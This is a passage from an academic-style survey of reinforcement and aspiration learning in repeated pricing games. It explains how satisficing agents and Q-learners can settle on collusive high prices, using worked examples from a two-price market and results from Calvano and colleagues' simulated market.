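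Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, let aspirations move, though only between long blocks of play. After each block, a player adjusts its aspiration according to how far its average payoff differed from it. They study pure steady states, in which each player keeps to one action. Every such state is individually rational, which means that it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself. It is also one of the following:

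- Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.
- A protected Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither player loses if the other departs from it.

Conversely, every Pareto-efficient pair of actions that gives both players strictly more than their guarantee is a steady state, and the process converges to it from a non-negligible set of starting aspirations. The same is true of a protected Nash equilibrium if it is strict, meaning that either player would lose by deviating alone.

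The two-price market has one steady state of each kind. Joint high prices are efficient and earn each seller 3, well above the 1 it can guarantee itself. Joint low prices are a protected equilibrium, because a seller earns 5 instead of 1 if its rival moves to the high price. When the sellers charge different prices, the outcome is not individually rational, since the undercut seller earns 0. The theorem therefore allows both collusion and competition, but it does not show that more starting aspirations lead to collusion than to competition.

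Protection affects how players respond to a mistake. If one of two low-price sellers charges high by mistake, it earns 0 and returns to the low price, while its rival earns 5 and becomes more likely to keep the low price. In an unprotected equilibrium, the same mistake would disappoint both players and prompt them to try other actions. Bendor and colleagues found in 1994 that such mistakes can eliminate the worse of two Nash equilibria in a coordination game, but never mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karandikar and colleagues could rule out long-run defection because aspirations in their model change during play, so the rival's windfall raises its aspiration level.

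### Why the partner has to stay the same

The results for high prices depend on the same two sellers meeting repeatedly. In the worked example, the undercutter's success and its rival's failure both made the low price more likely, and soon both sellers were charging it and earning a profit of 1 each. In a large population with random matching, the rival moves on to another seller, and the undercutter's gain persists because it next faces a seller it has not met before.

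Random matching also interferes with how sellers learn to charge high prices. When two sellers repeatedly charge high prices together, each becomes more likely to do so again, which benefits the other. If they separate after every round, each instead meets a stranger who has not become more likely to charge a high price. Vega-Redondo and Palomino found partial cooperation under random matching, so Bendor and colleagues' conclusion that mutual cooperation could not survive in this setting does not hold for every kind of aspiration learning.

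Bendor and colleagues also cite an older model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms expand profitable activities and contract those that make a loss. This amounts to satisficing with an aspiration of zero profit, and it leads to a competitive equilibrium.

### Stochastic collusion

Bendor's theorems describe where learning ends, but not how sellers get there or how long it takes. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated the process in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), using pairs of identical Bush-Mosteller agents. They studied one Prisoner's Dilemma extensively, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of ½. It differs from the two-price market only in that undercutting pays 4 instead of 5.

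Macy and Flache found two kinds of equilibrium that attract the learners. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, both players repeat actions that satisfy them. In a self-correcting equilibrium, they keep changing their action probabilities, but the upward and downward changes cancel on average. Macy and Flache used the term "stochastic collusion" for a random walk that carries both players from the self-correcting equilibrium into self-reinforcing cooperation.

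The self-correcting state is easy to calculate for the two-price market. Let both sellers charge high with the same probability p, and keep the aspiration at 2. Adding up the changes after each of the four possible outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, gives the expected change in p:

ℓ(1 − p)[(1 − p)² − 4p²]/3

The expected change in p is zero at p = ⅓ and at p = 1. It is negative between those values, so sellers with p above ⅓ drift back down on average. Izquierdo and colleagues report that the corresponding balance point in Macy and Flache's game is 0.37.

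Part of this downward pull comes from the size of the gain from undercutting. A profit of 5 reinforces undercutting three times as strongly as a profit of 3 reinforces the high price. If the agents registered only whether a payoff was satisfactory, with every stimulus equal to 1 or −1, the balance would be at one half. Gradual reinforcement against an aspiration is thus somewhat sensitive to this gain, although the agents don't try to maximise anything.

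The sellers can still settle on high prices even when their probabilities of charging high fall on average. Suppose each charges high with probability 0.99. In 98 per cent of rounds both do so, and each probability rises by less than 0.002. If one undercuts, its own probability falls to about 0.5 and its rival's to 0.66. These falls are rare but large enough to make the average change negative. As long as neither seller undercuts, however, both probabilities keep rising towards 1. In Macy and Flache's game, when both players cooperate with probability 0.9, the chance that they cooperate in every round from then on is about 44 per cent.

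That calculation also resolves a puzzle in the original simulations. Macy and Flache reported that every run in some experiments locked into cooperation. But the update never raises a probability all the way to 1, so a player could always defect in the next round. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that the players can still start cooperating and never stop. They add that a simulated probability of exactly 1 must come from something outside the model, such as computer rounding.

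### The window of workable aspirations

Stochastic collusion requires aspirations that both sellers can satisfy at once only if both charge the high price. In the two-price market, these aspirations lie between 1 and 3, the same range as for S-agents. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) prove in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* that two Bush-Mosteller learners with fixed aspirations in this range eventually lock in at the high price with probability 1.

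Some aspirations in the window work better than others. The following calculations apply the same update to the two-price market, with a learning rate of ½.

| Aspiration | Probability of the high price at the balance | Rounds with joint high prices at the balance | Chance of an endless run from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 2% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 8% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 11% | 29% |
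| 2.5 | 0.37 | 13% | 13% |
| 2.9 | 0.38 | 15% | less than 0.001% |

When aspirations are near the bottom of the window, joint low prices barely disappoint the sellers, so they seldom try high prices together. When they do, the profit far exceeds their aspirations and strongly reinforces the high price. Near the top, they try high prices together more often, but a profit of 3 barely exceeds their aspirations, so it reinforces the high price only weakly. The sellers reach joint high prices most easily at aspirations well inside the window, which fits Macy and Flache's finding that stochastic collusion works only in a limited range.

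When aspirations are below the window, joint low prices also satisfy both sellers. In a version of Macy and Flache's game with an aspiration of 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues started both players at a 90 per cent probability of cooperating. About 70 per cent of runs ended in cooperation and 30 per cent in defection. When aspirations are above the window, even joint high prices satisfy neither seller. The sellers' behaviour keeps fluctuating, and the pattern eventually stops depending on where they started.

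### How long the climb takes

For aspirations inside the window, the self-correcting state is temporary, but it may outlast any real market. Izquierdo and colleagues ran Macy and Flache's game 1,000 times at each of two learning rates, with both players starting at a 0.5 probability of cooperating. At a rate of ½, nearly all players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, their probabilities were still clustered around the balance of 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds, which would take more than 5,700 years if sellers changed prices once a day.

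A slow learner needs a much longer run of joint cooperation to escape the balance. At a learning rate of 1/16, one round of joint cooperation closes only 3 per cent of the gap between a player's current probability of cooperating and certainty, and at the balance such rounds occur about 13 per cent of the time. The other outcomes keep moving the players back towards the balance. The lower the learning rate, the more closely their behaviour follows the average change, which takes them to the balance and keeps them there.

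This limits how far the theorems apply to observable markets. In the two-price market with an aspiration of 2, sellers at the balance earn about 1.89 each. If the aspiration were instead near 1.86, average profit would match it for as long as the balance lasted. Bendor's consistency requirement rules out such a state in the limit, but slow learners could remain in it throughout any period an economist might study.

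Prices at the balance are also above the competitive level. With an aspiration of 2, each seller charges the high price a third of the time, which gives a collusion index of 0.33 measured by price and 0.44 measured by profit. A moderately high index therefore does not show that two satisficing sellers have locked in, because both may still often be dissatisfied.

### What small errors do

In the model without errors, sellers that have become almost certain to cooperate may never undercut again. Izquierdo and colleagues added a small probability that a player takes the opposite of the action it selected. Unbroken cooperation then cannot last forever, because a player will eventually defect by mistake.

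The damage errors do to cooperation depends on how fast the players learn. With an aspiration of 2, a learning rate of ½ and one error per 1,000 choices, cooperation occasionally broke down but soon returned. At a rate of ¼, the players usually took many rounds to recover and spent longer around the balance. More frequent errors reduced cooperation further.

When aspirations are below the window, even rare errors can change which outcome lasts. If one player accidentally undercuts the high price, it succeeds and the other fails, and both become more likely to defect. If they then defect together, both are satisfied and may keep defecting. Accidentally setting a high price during joint defection has no comparable effect, because the player that does so does badly and its partner does well. In the simulations with an aspiration of 0.5, errors led the players away from cooperation even though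 most error-free runs had reached it. Izquierdo and colleagues take this as strong evidence, though not a proof, that only mutual defection remains in the long run as errors become very rare.

In Bendor's model, players would not keep an aspiration of 0.5 after earning at least 1 for a long time. So whether an error helps or harms high prices also depends on how aspirations change afterward.

### Fast reactions and slow aspirations

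Macy and Flache found that letting aspirations follow profits, which could bring them into the window, did not solve the problem. Their agents got used to whatever they were earning, which made cooperation less stable and defection more stable. The payoffs of the two-price market show why. Once an aspiration has risen to nearly 3, another profit of 3 provides almost no reinforcement, while being undercut has its maximum effect. Once it has fallen to nearly 1, joint low prices no longer disappoint the agent.

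Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, traced much of the difficulty to weak reactions. They simulated a game with exactly the payoffs of the two-price market and replaced Macy and Flache's stimulus with

s = tanh[β(r − A)]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β sets how sharply it responds. There is no separate learning rate. With β at 3, a profit 0.1 above the aspiration moves the probability of repeating the action 29 per cent of the way to 1. In Macy and Flache's version, with an aspiration of 2.9 and a learning rate of ½, the same difference moves it less than 2 per cent of the way.

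When β was above about 2.7 and aspirations adapted slowly, the agents cooperated in a large share of rounds, and 100 rounds were enough for this cooperation to develop. It survived at a somewhat lower level when players took the wrong action 10 per cent of the time. Agents that react this strongly follow nearly the same rule as win-stay, lose-shift, so that behaviour is built into them. Although the rule can coordinate with a copy of itself, it does not always maximise its payoff. Against tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last action, the learner earned about 2.5 per round, while constant cooperation would have earned it 3.

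Strong reactions also allow errors to rescue sellers from low prices. Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, show how this works for learners that start with aspirations below the payoff from mutual defection. Without errors they stay there. In the two-price market, suppose both aspirations have reached 1 and one seller charges high by mistake:

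1. The rival earns 5, and its aspiration rises above 1.
2. Both charge low in the next round. The rival is no longer satisfied with 1 and tries the high price.
3. The seller that made the mistake has stayed low. It now earns 5, and its aspiration rises above 1 as well.

If the rival's aspiration is still above 1 after its own round without profit, the profit from joint low prices now falls short of both sellers' aspirations, and both switch to the high price. The rival's aspiration stays above 1 only if λ, the weight on the old aspiration, is more than ½. With Tanabe and Masuda's own payoffs, where mutual defection pays more, λ has to exceed about 0.82.

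High prices therefore depend on sellers changing their actions readily after a success or failure, but revising their aspirations slowly enough that one bad round does not make low profits acceptable. Aspirations can also move too slowly to correct a bad start. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, λ had to be below about 0.97 for aspirations to settle within 1,000 rounds. Above that, sellers cooperated reliably only if their aspirations began between 1 and 3.

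## Proofs about Q-learners, which are built to maximise

Pairs of Q-learners can charge high prices for long periods, even though a Q-learner has no aspiration level and tries to maximise, so it should leave a high price that earns 3 when undercutting earns 5. The simplest proofs are about learners without memory, which keep one estimate for each price and cannot make their next price depend on the rival's last price.

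### How two sellers' estimates become coupled

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace such high prices to a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. It arises because a Q-learner updates its estimate of a price's value only when it charges that price, even if the rival's behaviour has changed since. If two sellers tend to change price at about the same time, each mostly tries the high and low prices while its rival is charging the same price. The high price then looks better, although undercutting it would earn more.

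For example, suppose that in the two-price market the discount factor δ is 0, so that each estimate is a weighted average of the profits a price has earned, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Sellers A and B have charged the high price for a long time, and both value it at 3.00 and the low price at 2.90. In round 1, A experiments with the low price, and nobody experiments after that.

| Round | Prices (A, B) | Profits (A, B) | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
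|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.00, 2.90 | 3.00, 2.90 |
| 1 | low, high | 5, 0 | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | low, low | 1, 1 | 3.00, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | high, low | 0, 5 | 2.70, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.94 |
| 4 | low, low | 1, 1 | 2.70, 2.71 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | low, low | 1, 1 | 2.70, 2.54 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | high, high | 3, 3 | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

After round 1, both sellers prefer the low price, because A has just earned 5 there and B has just earned nothing at the high price. But the low price pays only 1 when both charge it, and its estimated value falls each time they do. A goes back to the high price too early, in round 3, and B undercuts it. By the end of round 5, the low price's estimated value has fallen so far that both sellers switch to the high price together. Their estimates for the high price held at 2.70 in rounds 4 and 5 because neither seller was charging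 it. From round 6 those estimates climb back towards 3, until further experiments make the low price look attractive again.

The episode resembles a price war followed by a truce, but sellers without memory cannot be carrying out a punishment scheme.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the mechanism in a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each of two players has 2 dollars and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more, but the advantage shrinks as g approaches 2. To make the problem tractable, they replace the random individual updates with a continuous flow of average ones, which approximates learners with very small learning rates, and they give both players identical starting estimates. The outcome then depends on whether the exploration rate ε is below

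1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At or above this threshold, both players always end up preferring to defect. Below it, some starting estimates still lead to defection, while others lead the players to value the two actions equally and cooperate at least half the time. For g = 1.8 the threshold is two thirds, far above the exploration rates of 0.1 or less that are usual in simulations. For the two-price market, the same equations give a threshold of about 0.35. With an exploration rate of 0.1, two coupled sellers would prefer the high price 94 per cent of the time.

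Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* for games in which a player pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. They attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains the better action throughout. The table shows this bias in round 6, when each seller values the low price at less than 2.6, although a seller would earn 5 by charging it alone.

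### Rare experiments favour the competitive price

Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and let the learning rate shrink. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, instead fix the learning rate and let exploration become ever rarer. They look for stochastically stable states, which are those where the learners still spend a positive share of their time as the exploration rate approaches zero. Two memoryless learners that never explore can get stuck at any common price, but only the competitive price is stochastically stable when exploration is arbitrarily rare but never stops.

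The theorem covers two sellers with identical payoffs that update only the price they charge. It also requires the following:

- The seller with the higher price always earns the same minimal payoff.
- From any common price above the lowest, some lower price would earn a seller more.
- A higher price from the rival never hurts a seller.
- The chance of trying an inferior price may vary from price to price, but all these chances must shrink at the same rate.

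The two-price market meets the conditions on payoffs. The low price always earns at least 1, so when δ is 0, a seller whose estimate for the high price has fallen below 1 charges that price only as an experiment. If both sellers are in this position and only one tries the high price, that seller earns nothing and its estimate for the high price falls further. They can leave the low price only if both experiment in the same round, which is far less likely than a single experiment when exploration is rare.

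Leaving the high price, by contrast, takes only a series of single experiments. In the episode in the table, the sellers returned to the high price, but their estimates for the low price fell. Suppose that A alone keeps experimenting, with pauses long enough for the estimates for the high price to recover to 3. The next two episodes also end at the high price, but they lower B's estimate for the low price from 2.57 to 2.41 and then to 1.93. B now takes longer to respond to being undercut, and its estimate for the high price falls further each time. In the episode after that, both sellers' estimates for the high price fall below 1, and the sellers stay at the low price.

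How long this takes depends heavily on the discount factor, δ. Each update includes the discounted value of the best action, so if the best estimate is 30 and δ is 0.9, even the estimate for a price that earns nothing moves towards 27. Experimenting with a bad price can therefore raise its estimate again after earlier price wars had lowered it. Xu and Zhao describe the process as a random walk in which some experiments bring the sellers closer to the competitive price and others take them further away. The expected time grows in proportion to the distance from that price if steps towards it are more likely, and exponentially if steps away are more likely.

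In their simulations of two sellers with 100 possible prices, the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. High prices can therefore last longer than any simulation of ordinary length and still be temporary. Stopping just one seller from trying unprofitable prices made the walk lead towards competition.

Xu and Zhao also tested the continuous approximation in the pool game. It predicts more cooperation when players explore less, but in simulations with g up to 1.6, cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation. With exploration this rare, cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 raised the value of g needed for cooperation from about 1.6 to about 1.8, even though lower learning rates should have brought the simulations closer to the theory. In the approximation, identical learners always stay identical, whereas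 in a simulation one player happens to experiment first and their estimates drift apart. The two-price market has no exact counterpart in this family of games, but its payoffs come closest to a g between 1.2 and 1.5. High prices in that market would probably not survive if the learners experimented this rarely.

How learners explore matters, as well as how often. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) finds that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether memoryless learners cooperate or defect once they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, his analysis sets the discount factor to 0 and shows that cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration. Under that rule, an agent tries an action less often the lower its estimated value. If a price war leaves the low price with a poor estimate, the agent is less likely to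 undercut again, which protects the high price.

### Getting out of the low price

If the low price is so hard to leave, the owner of a pricing program might profit by changing the program. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studies Q-learners that add a fixed bonus, or bias, to the estimate of one action before they choose, but still update their estimates in the usual way. Each owner selects the bias that earns it the most, given the other owner's choice.

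Compte starts from what he calls a Q-trap, in which the learners' estimates favour actions that keep payoffs low and occasional exploration does not get them out. Suppose that both sellers in the two-price market value the low price at 1 and the high price at 0, with δ at 0 and α at 0.1. If both try the high price in the same round, each earns 3, but its estimate for that price rises only to 0.3, which is still below 1. With an exploration rate of 0.1, this happens on average once in 400 rounds. With a bias of 0.75 towards the high price, one such round is enough to keep both sellers at the high price, because 0.3 plus 0.75 exceeds 1.

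Such a bias sometimes makes the seller pass up the action with the better estimate, but it can still raise profit by making spells at the low price rarer and shorter. A very strong bias is unprofitable, because an unbiased rival eventually discovers that it can undercut without a response. Among moderate biases, Compte finds pairs that neither owner wants to change and that produce more cooperation than ordinary Q-learning. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, memoryless learners with such biases mostly charge more than the competitive price. These findings come from simulations over a fixed horizon, not from a general theorem, and Compte notes that a bias towards less cooperation could in principle be the profitable one.

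Random payoffs make the trap worse for unbiased learners, especially when each seller's profits fluctuate independently, because the sellers can leave it only by changing their prices together. Compte also objects to the continuous approximation because, with instantaneous feedback, two learners never experiment at the same time, which is the only way they could escape the low price.

### What one-period memory adds

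A Q-learner with one-period memory can respond to an undercut. It has 16 strategies in the two-price market, one for each way of assigning prices to the four possible outcomes of the last round. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) list the three that can be equilibria when both players use the same strategy. They credit the result partly to *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021).

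| Prices in the last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | low | high | high |
| Own high, rival's low | low | low | low |
| Own low, rival's high | low | low | low |
| Both low | low | low | high |

Always defecting is the best reply to itself at any discount factor. Grim trigger, the threat of low prices after any undercut, again needs a discount factor of at least ½ in the two-price market. Win-stay, lose-shift is never a best reply to itself there, because undercutting earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds at the high price, and any discounting makes undercutting more profitable. If undercutting paid 4 instead of 5, the strategy would deter it when 3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ, or δ ≥ ½. Bertrand and colleagues show that, in general, δ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P) and exploration must be rare.

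When win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, it recovers from experiments better than grim trigger does. After one undercut, grim trigger keeps both sellers at the low price until they happen to try the high price together, while win-stay, lose-shift returns them to the high price after one round of joint low prices. Geng and colleagues find that grim trigger becomes unstable when patient learners seldom explore, and that learners in their simulations reliably acquire win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for these learners, because a patient learner does better against it by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting.

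A strategy can be an equilibrium without learners ever finding it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can find it, even if they begin by always defecting. Their theorem covers self-play, in which both agents choose actions from the same table of estimates. In the simplest version, the agents never explore, and they start from a round in which both defected.

The starting estimates must also be optimistic, but only within limits. Take the two-price market with an undercutting payoff of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. Earning 1 for ever is then worth 10, and earning 3 for ever is worth 30. Alternating between joint low and joint high prices, starting with low, is worth about 19.5. The theorem requires the following:

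- After joint low prices, the estimate for the high price starts between 10 and 19.5.
- After joint high prices, the estimate for the high price starts between 19.5 and 30, and above the estimate for the low price after joint low prices.

Suppose that after joint low prices the agents value the low price at 20 and the high price at 15, and that after joint high prices they value them at 26 and 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, learning then runs as follows:

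1. Both charge the low price for 69 rounds. Its estimate sinks from 20 towards 10 and finally falls below 15.
2. Both charge the high price in round 70. They still prefer the low price after joint high prices, so they go back to it in round 71. It earns only 1, and its estimate in that situation falls from 26 to just under 25.
3. Both charge the high price in round 72 and, because it now has the better estimate after joint high prices too, in every round from then on.

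The resulting table prescribes win-stay, lose-shift, but the agents have learned only half of it. Because they share a table and never explore, they always charge the same price and never undercut each other. The instruction to charge the low price after an undercut is therefore left over from the starting table, and the payoff from undercutting never affects their estimates. Bertrand and colleagues assume a discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but these agents would follow the same path even if the payoff from undercutting were 5 and the strategy were not a best reply to itself.

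A second theorem covers agents that explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents are very likely to reach either win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy called lose-shift, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Agents that use lose-shift charge the high price only after both have charged the low price, so they alternate between high and low prices and average a profit of 2. The proof shows that the agents are unlikely to experiment often enough along the way to disturb their estimates much. It therefore establishes that they reach one of these strategies, but not that they keep it forever.

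In simulations, Bertrand and colleagues found that cooperation was most likely when both rates were small, and that it did not occur when agents took the lower-rated action in 20 per cent of rounds. Agents that stored their estimates in a neural network instead of a table also moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

The proofs assume that the learners share a table of estimates, which competing firms would not normally do. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, in which learners without a shared table switched between strategies but cooperated most of the time, chiefly through win-stay, lose-shift. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also simulated pairs of separate learners and found that cooperation depends not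 only on whether grim trigger is an equilibrium but also on how much a player loses when it cooperates and the other defects, a payoff that does not appear in the condition for grim trigger. Meylahn and Schäfer find that separate learners can spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies even when they never stop exploring.

### Does a value estimate act as an aspiration level?

Banchio and Mantegazza observe that the aspiration models of Karandikar et al. and Bendor et al. produce a form of collusion similar to coupling. Interpreting a Q-learner's value estimate as an aspiration level goes further than they do, and is only partly right.

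The estimate for the action in use does move like an aspiration. Consider a memoryless Q-learner that keeps taking its highest-rated action. Multiplying the estimate for that action by 1 − δ turns it into a profit per round, A. The Q-learning update then becomes

A ← λA + (1 − λ)r, with λ = 1 − α(1 − δ)

This is Crandall and Goodrich's aspiration update. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, λ = 0.99. But a payoff below A does not by itself make the Q-learner search.

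A Q-learner instead changes action when its estimate for the current action falls below its best estimate among the unused actions, like the leftover 19.85 in the first Q-learning example. In the two-price market with δ at 0 and no exploration, joint high prices last as long as both sellers value the unused low price at less than 3, and joint low prices last as long as both value the unused high price at less than 1. If the unused estimates are between 1 and 3, only joint high prices can last, and S-agents with aspirations in the same range also settle only there. Q-learners match S-agents most closely when the learning rate is 1, because each estimate is then the last profit from that price. The learner follows win-stay, lose-shift with the other price's last profit as its aspiration level, changing price when its latest profit is lower. At lower learning rates, a single bad round may not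 cause a change.

Memoryless Q-learners behave like satisficers between experiments, but they respond differently to the results of an experiment. Suppose two sellers have been charging the low price and one then accidentally charges the high price, so that its rival earns 5. If the rival is an S-agent, it raises its aspiration and starts to search. If it is a Q-learner, it credits the 5 to the low price. With δ at 0 and α at 0.1, its estimate for that price rises from 1 to 1.4, which strengthens its preference for the low price. This helps explain why rare disturbances lead to cooperation most of the time in Karandikar and colleagues' model of satisficers, but to the competitive price in Xu and Zhao's model of Q-learners.

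The two families also differ in how win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoff from undercutting. S-agents with aspirations between 1 and 3 behave the same way whether undercutting pays 4 or 5, because both payoffs satisfy them. For a Q-learner with one-period memory that faces a win-stay, lose-shift rival, the difference determines whether undercutting is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the high price is worth 30. Undercutting once is worth 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2 if it pays 4, but 30.2 if it pays 5. If undercutting pays 4, a learner that keeps the high price because it has estimated these values correctly is maximising, even if its prices match a satisficer's. If undercutting pays 5, the learner keeps the high price only if it has failed to learn what undercutting is worth.

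Some learning rules combine the two principles. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players that form beliefs about their rivals' strategies, choose a nearly best reply and discard beliefs that fail a statistical test. A player whose belief passes may still explore, but it explores less often the higher the payoff it expects, with no sharp aspiration level. If all players use the same exploration rule, then as exploration and testing errors become rare, they spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff. This is because the worst-off player is the most likely to explore and so to upset any other outcome.

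In repeated quantity competition, this selection favours collusion. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe the market accurately enough, every firm earns more than in the competitive equilibrium. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit. In Dixon's model, firms that replied optimally to a rival's current action destroyed collusion. Wang and Wu's firms instead reply to strategies that depend on past outcomes, so restricting output can be the best reply.

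## Simulated markets with learning sellers

Most proofs about Q-learners concern games with two actions. To see how high prices go when sellers have more choices, economists run simulations, many of which reuse the market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues designed for their 2020 study. The sellers in that market have no aspiration level. Like the sellers in the other simulations described here, they try to maximise profit, so the results are relevant to satisficing only for what they show about the mechanism that keeps prices high.

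### The standard market

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round both set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one seller, from the other or from neither. Seller 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products (2 for both) and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing (0). The parameter μ, set at ¼, measures how different the products seem to customers. The smaller it is, the more customers a seller gains by being slightly cheaper. Each sale earns the seller its price minus 1. The formula gives these results:

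| Prices | Shares of customers | Customers who buy nothing | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (1.473) | 47%, 47% | 6% | 0.223, 0.223 |
| Both joint-profit (1.925) | 36%, 36% | 27% | 0.337, 0.337 |
| One seller at 1.66, rival at 1.925 | 62%, 22% | 16% | 0.412, 0.201 |

In a single round, the most profitable reply to the joint-profit price of 1.925 is 1.66. This raises the undercutter's profit by 22 per cent, whereas undercutting in the two-price market raised it by two thirds. If sellers answered any undercut by charging competitive prices for ever, they could therefore sustain the joint-profit price with a discount factor of only about 0.4.

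The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. With one-period memory, each seller distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and keeps 15 estimates for each, or 3,375 in all. Every estimate starts at what the price would earn in the long run against a rival pricing at random. The discount factor is 0.95. The exploration rate after t rounds is e^(−βt), so the sellers begin by choosing entirely at random and experiment less over time.

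Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate α, which ranged from 0.025 to 0.25, and ran 1,000 sessions of each. They treated learning as complete once the best-rated price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of the range, with α at 0.125 and β at 0.00001, this took 850,000 rounds on average. After 100,000 rounds, such sellers still choose at random 37 per cent of the time. (Calvano and colleagues print 14 per cent, which their formula gives for the fastest decline they tried.)

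### How high the prices go

The average profit index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all these combinations, and 0.85 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. If both sellers charged the same constant price, an index of 0.85 would correspond to a price of about 1.77, 20 per cent above the competitive price. An index calculated from price instead of profit would be only 0.65, because profit changes little as prices approach the level that maximises joint profit.

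The sellers reached these profits in different ways. In 28 per cent of sessions they settled on one common price, and in another 37 per cent each kept to a different constant price. In the rest, prices moved in cycles, most of them two rounds long. Cycles of three or more rounds occurred in 12 per cent of sessions, which had a lower average index of 0.79.

A satisficer can keep a high price without memory or patience, because it only compares its latest profit with its aspiration, but the sellers in this market needed both. Without memory, their profits were only slightly above what the coarse list of prices can produce by itself. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, and the price list could account for 0.12 of that. This suggests that the sellers' estimates reflected something about how a rival responds to an undercut, which an aspiration rule does not consider.

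However, the discount factor δ also affects how fast the estimates move, which weakens the evidence on patience. With α at 0.15, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 lowers λ, the weight on past experience, from 0.99 to 0.90 for a seller that keeps its price. Aspiration learners also find it harder to hold high prices when λ falls, so a drop in the index doesn't by itself distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. Calvano and colleagues use the same effect to explain why the index in their results unexpectedly rises slightly as δ falls below 0.35.

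In a variant closer to satisficing, Calvano and colleagues gave every price the same high starting estimate and switched off random exploration. Each price fell short of its estimate when first tried, so the seller moved on to another, much as an S-agent searches when its aspiration starts too high. These sellers colluded almost perfectly. However, they still compared each price with the estimated value of the other prices, not with an aspiration level.

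### More sellers and less regular markets

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market itself, one feature at a time.

| Change to the standard market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost halved | 0.76 |
| Small random shifts in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
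| One of the sellers enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The index fell with more sellers partly because learning became harder. Each seller has to fill in about 50,000 estimates when there are three sellers and more than 750,000 when there are four, yet exploration faded at the same speed. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer and lowered their learning rate, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

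Unequal costs reduced profits for a different reason. To maximise joint profit, the lower-cost seller would have to take some of its rival's customers, and the rival could earn less than under competition. The learners instead settled on prices that gave the higher-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain.

Entry and exit weakened coordination the most, even though they were rare. A seller that entered stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The sellers had to learn separate responses for when that seller was present and when it was absent, and undercutting remained profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

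### Sellers that choose quantities

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) had already shown high profits among Q-learners. In its market, each firm chooses how much to produce at a cost of 4 per unit, and the price is 40 minus total output. In the competitive equilibrium, two firms produce 24 units in total and earn a combined profit of 288, but they could earn 324 by producing 18.

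With a learning rate of 0.5, two firms without memory produced 20.8 units on average after a million rounds, for a profit index of 0.74. With six firms the index was 0.83, so the extra competitors did not bring profits closer to the competitive level. Memory had no consistent effect. Patient firms with a memory restricted output more than memoryless firms in markets with two firms, but less in markets with four or five.

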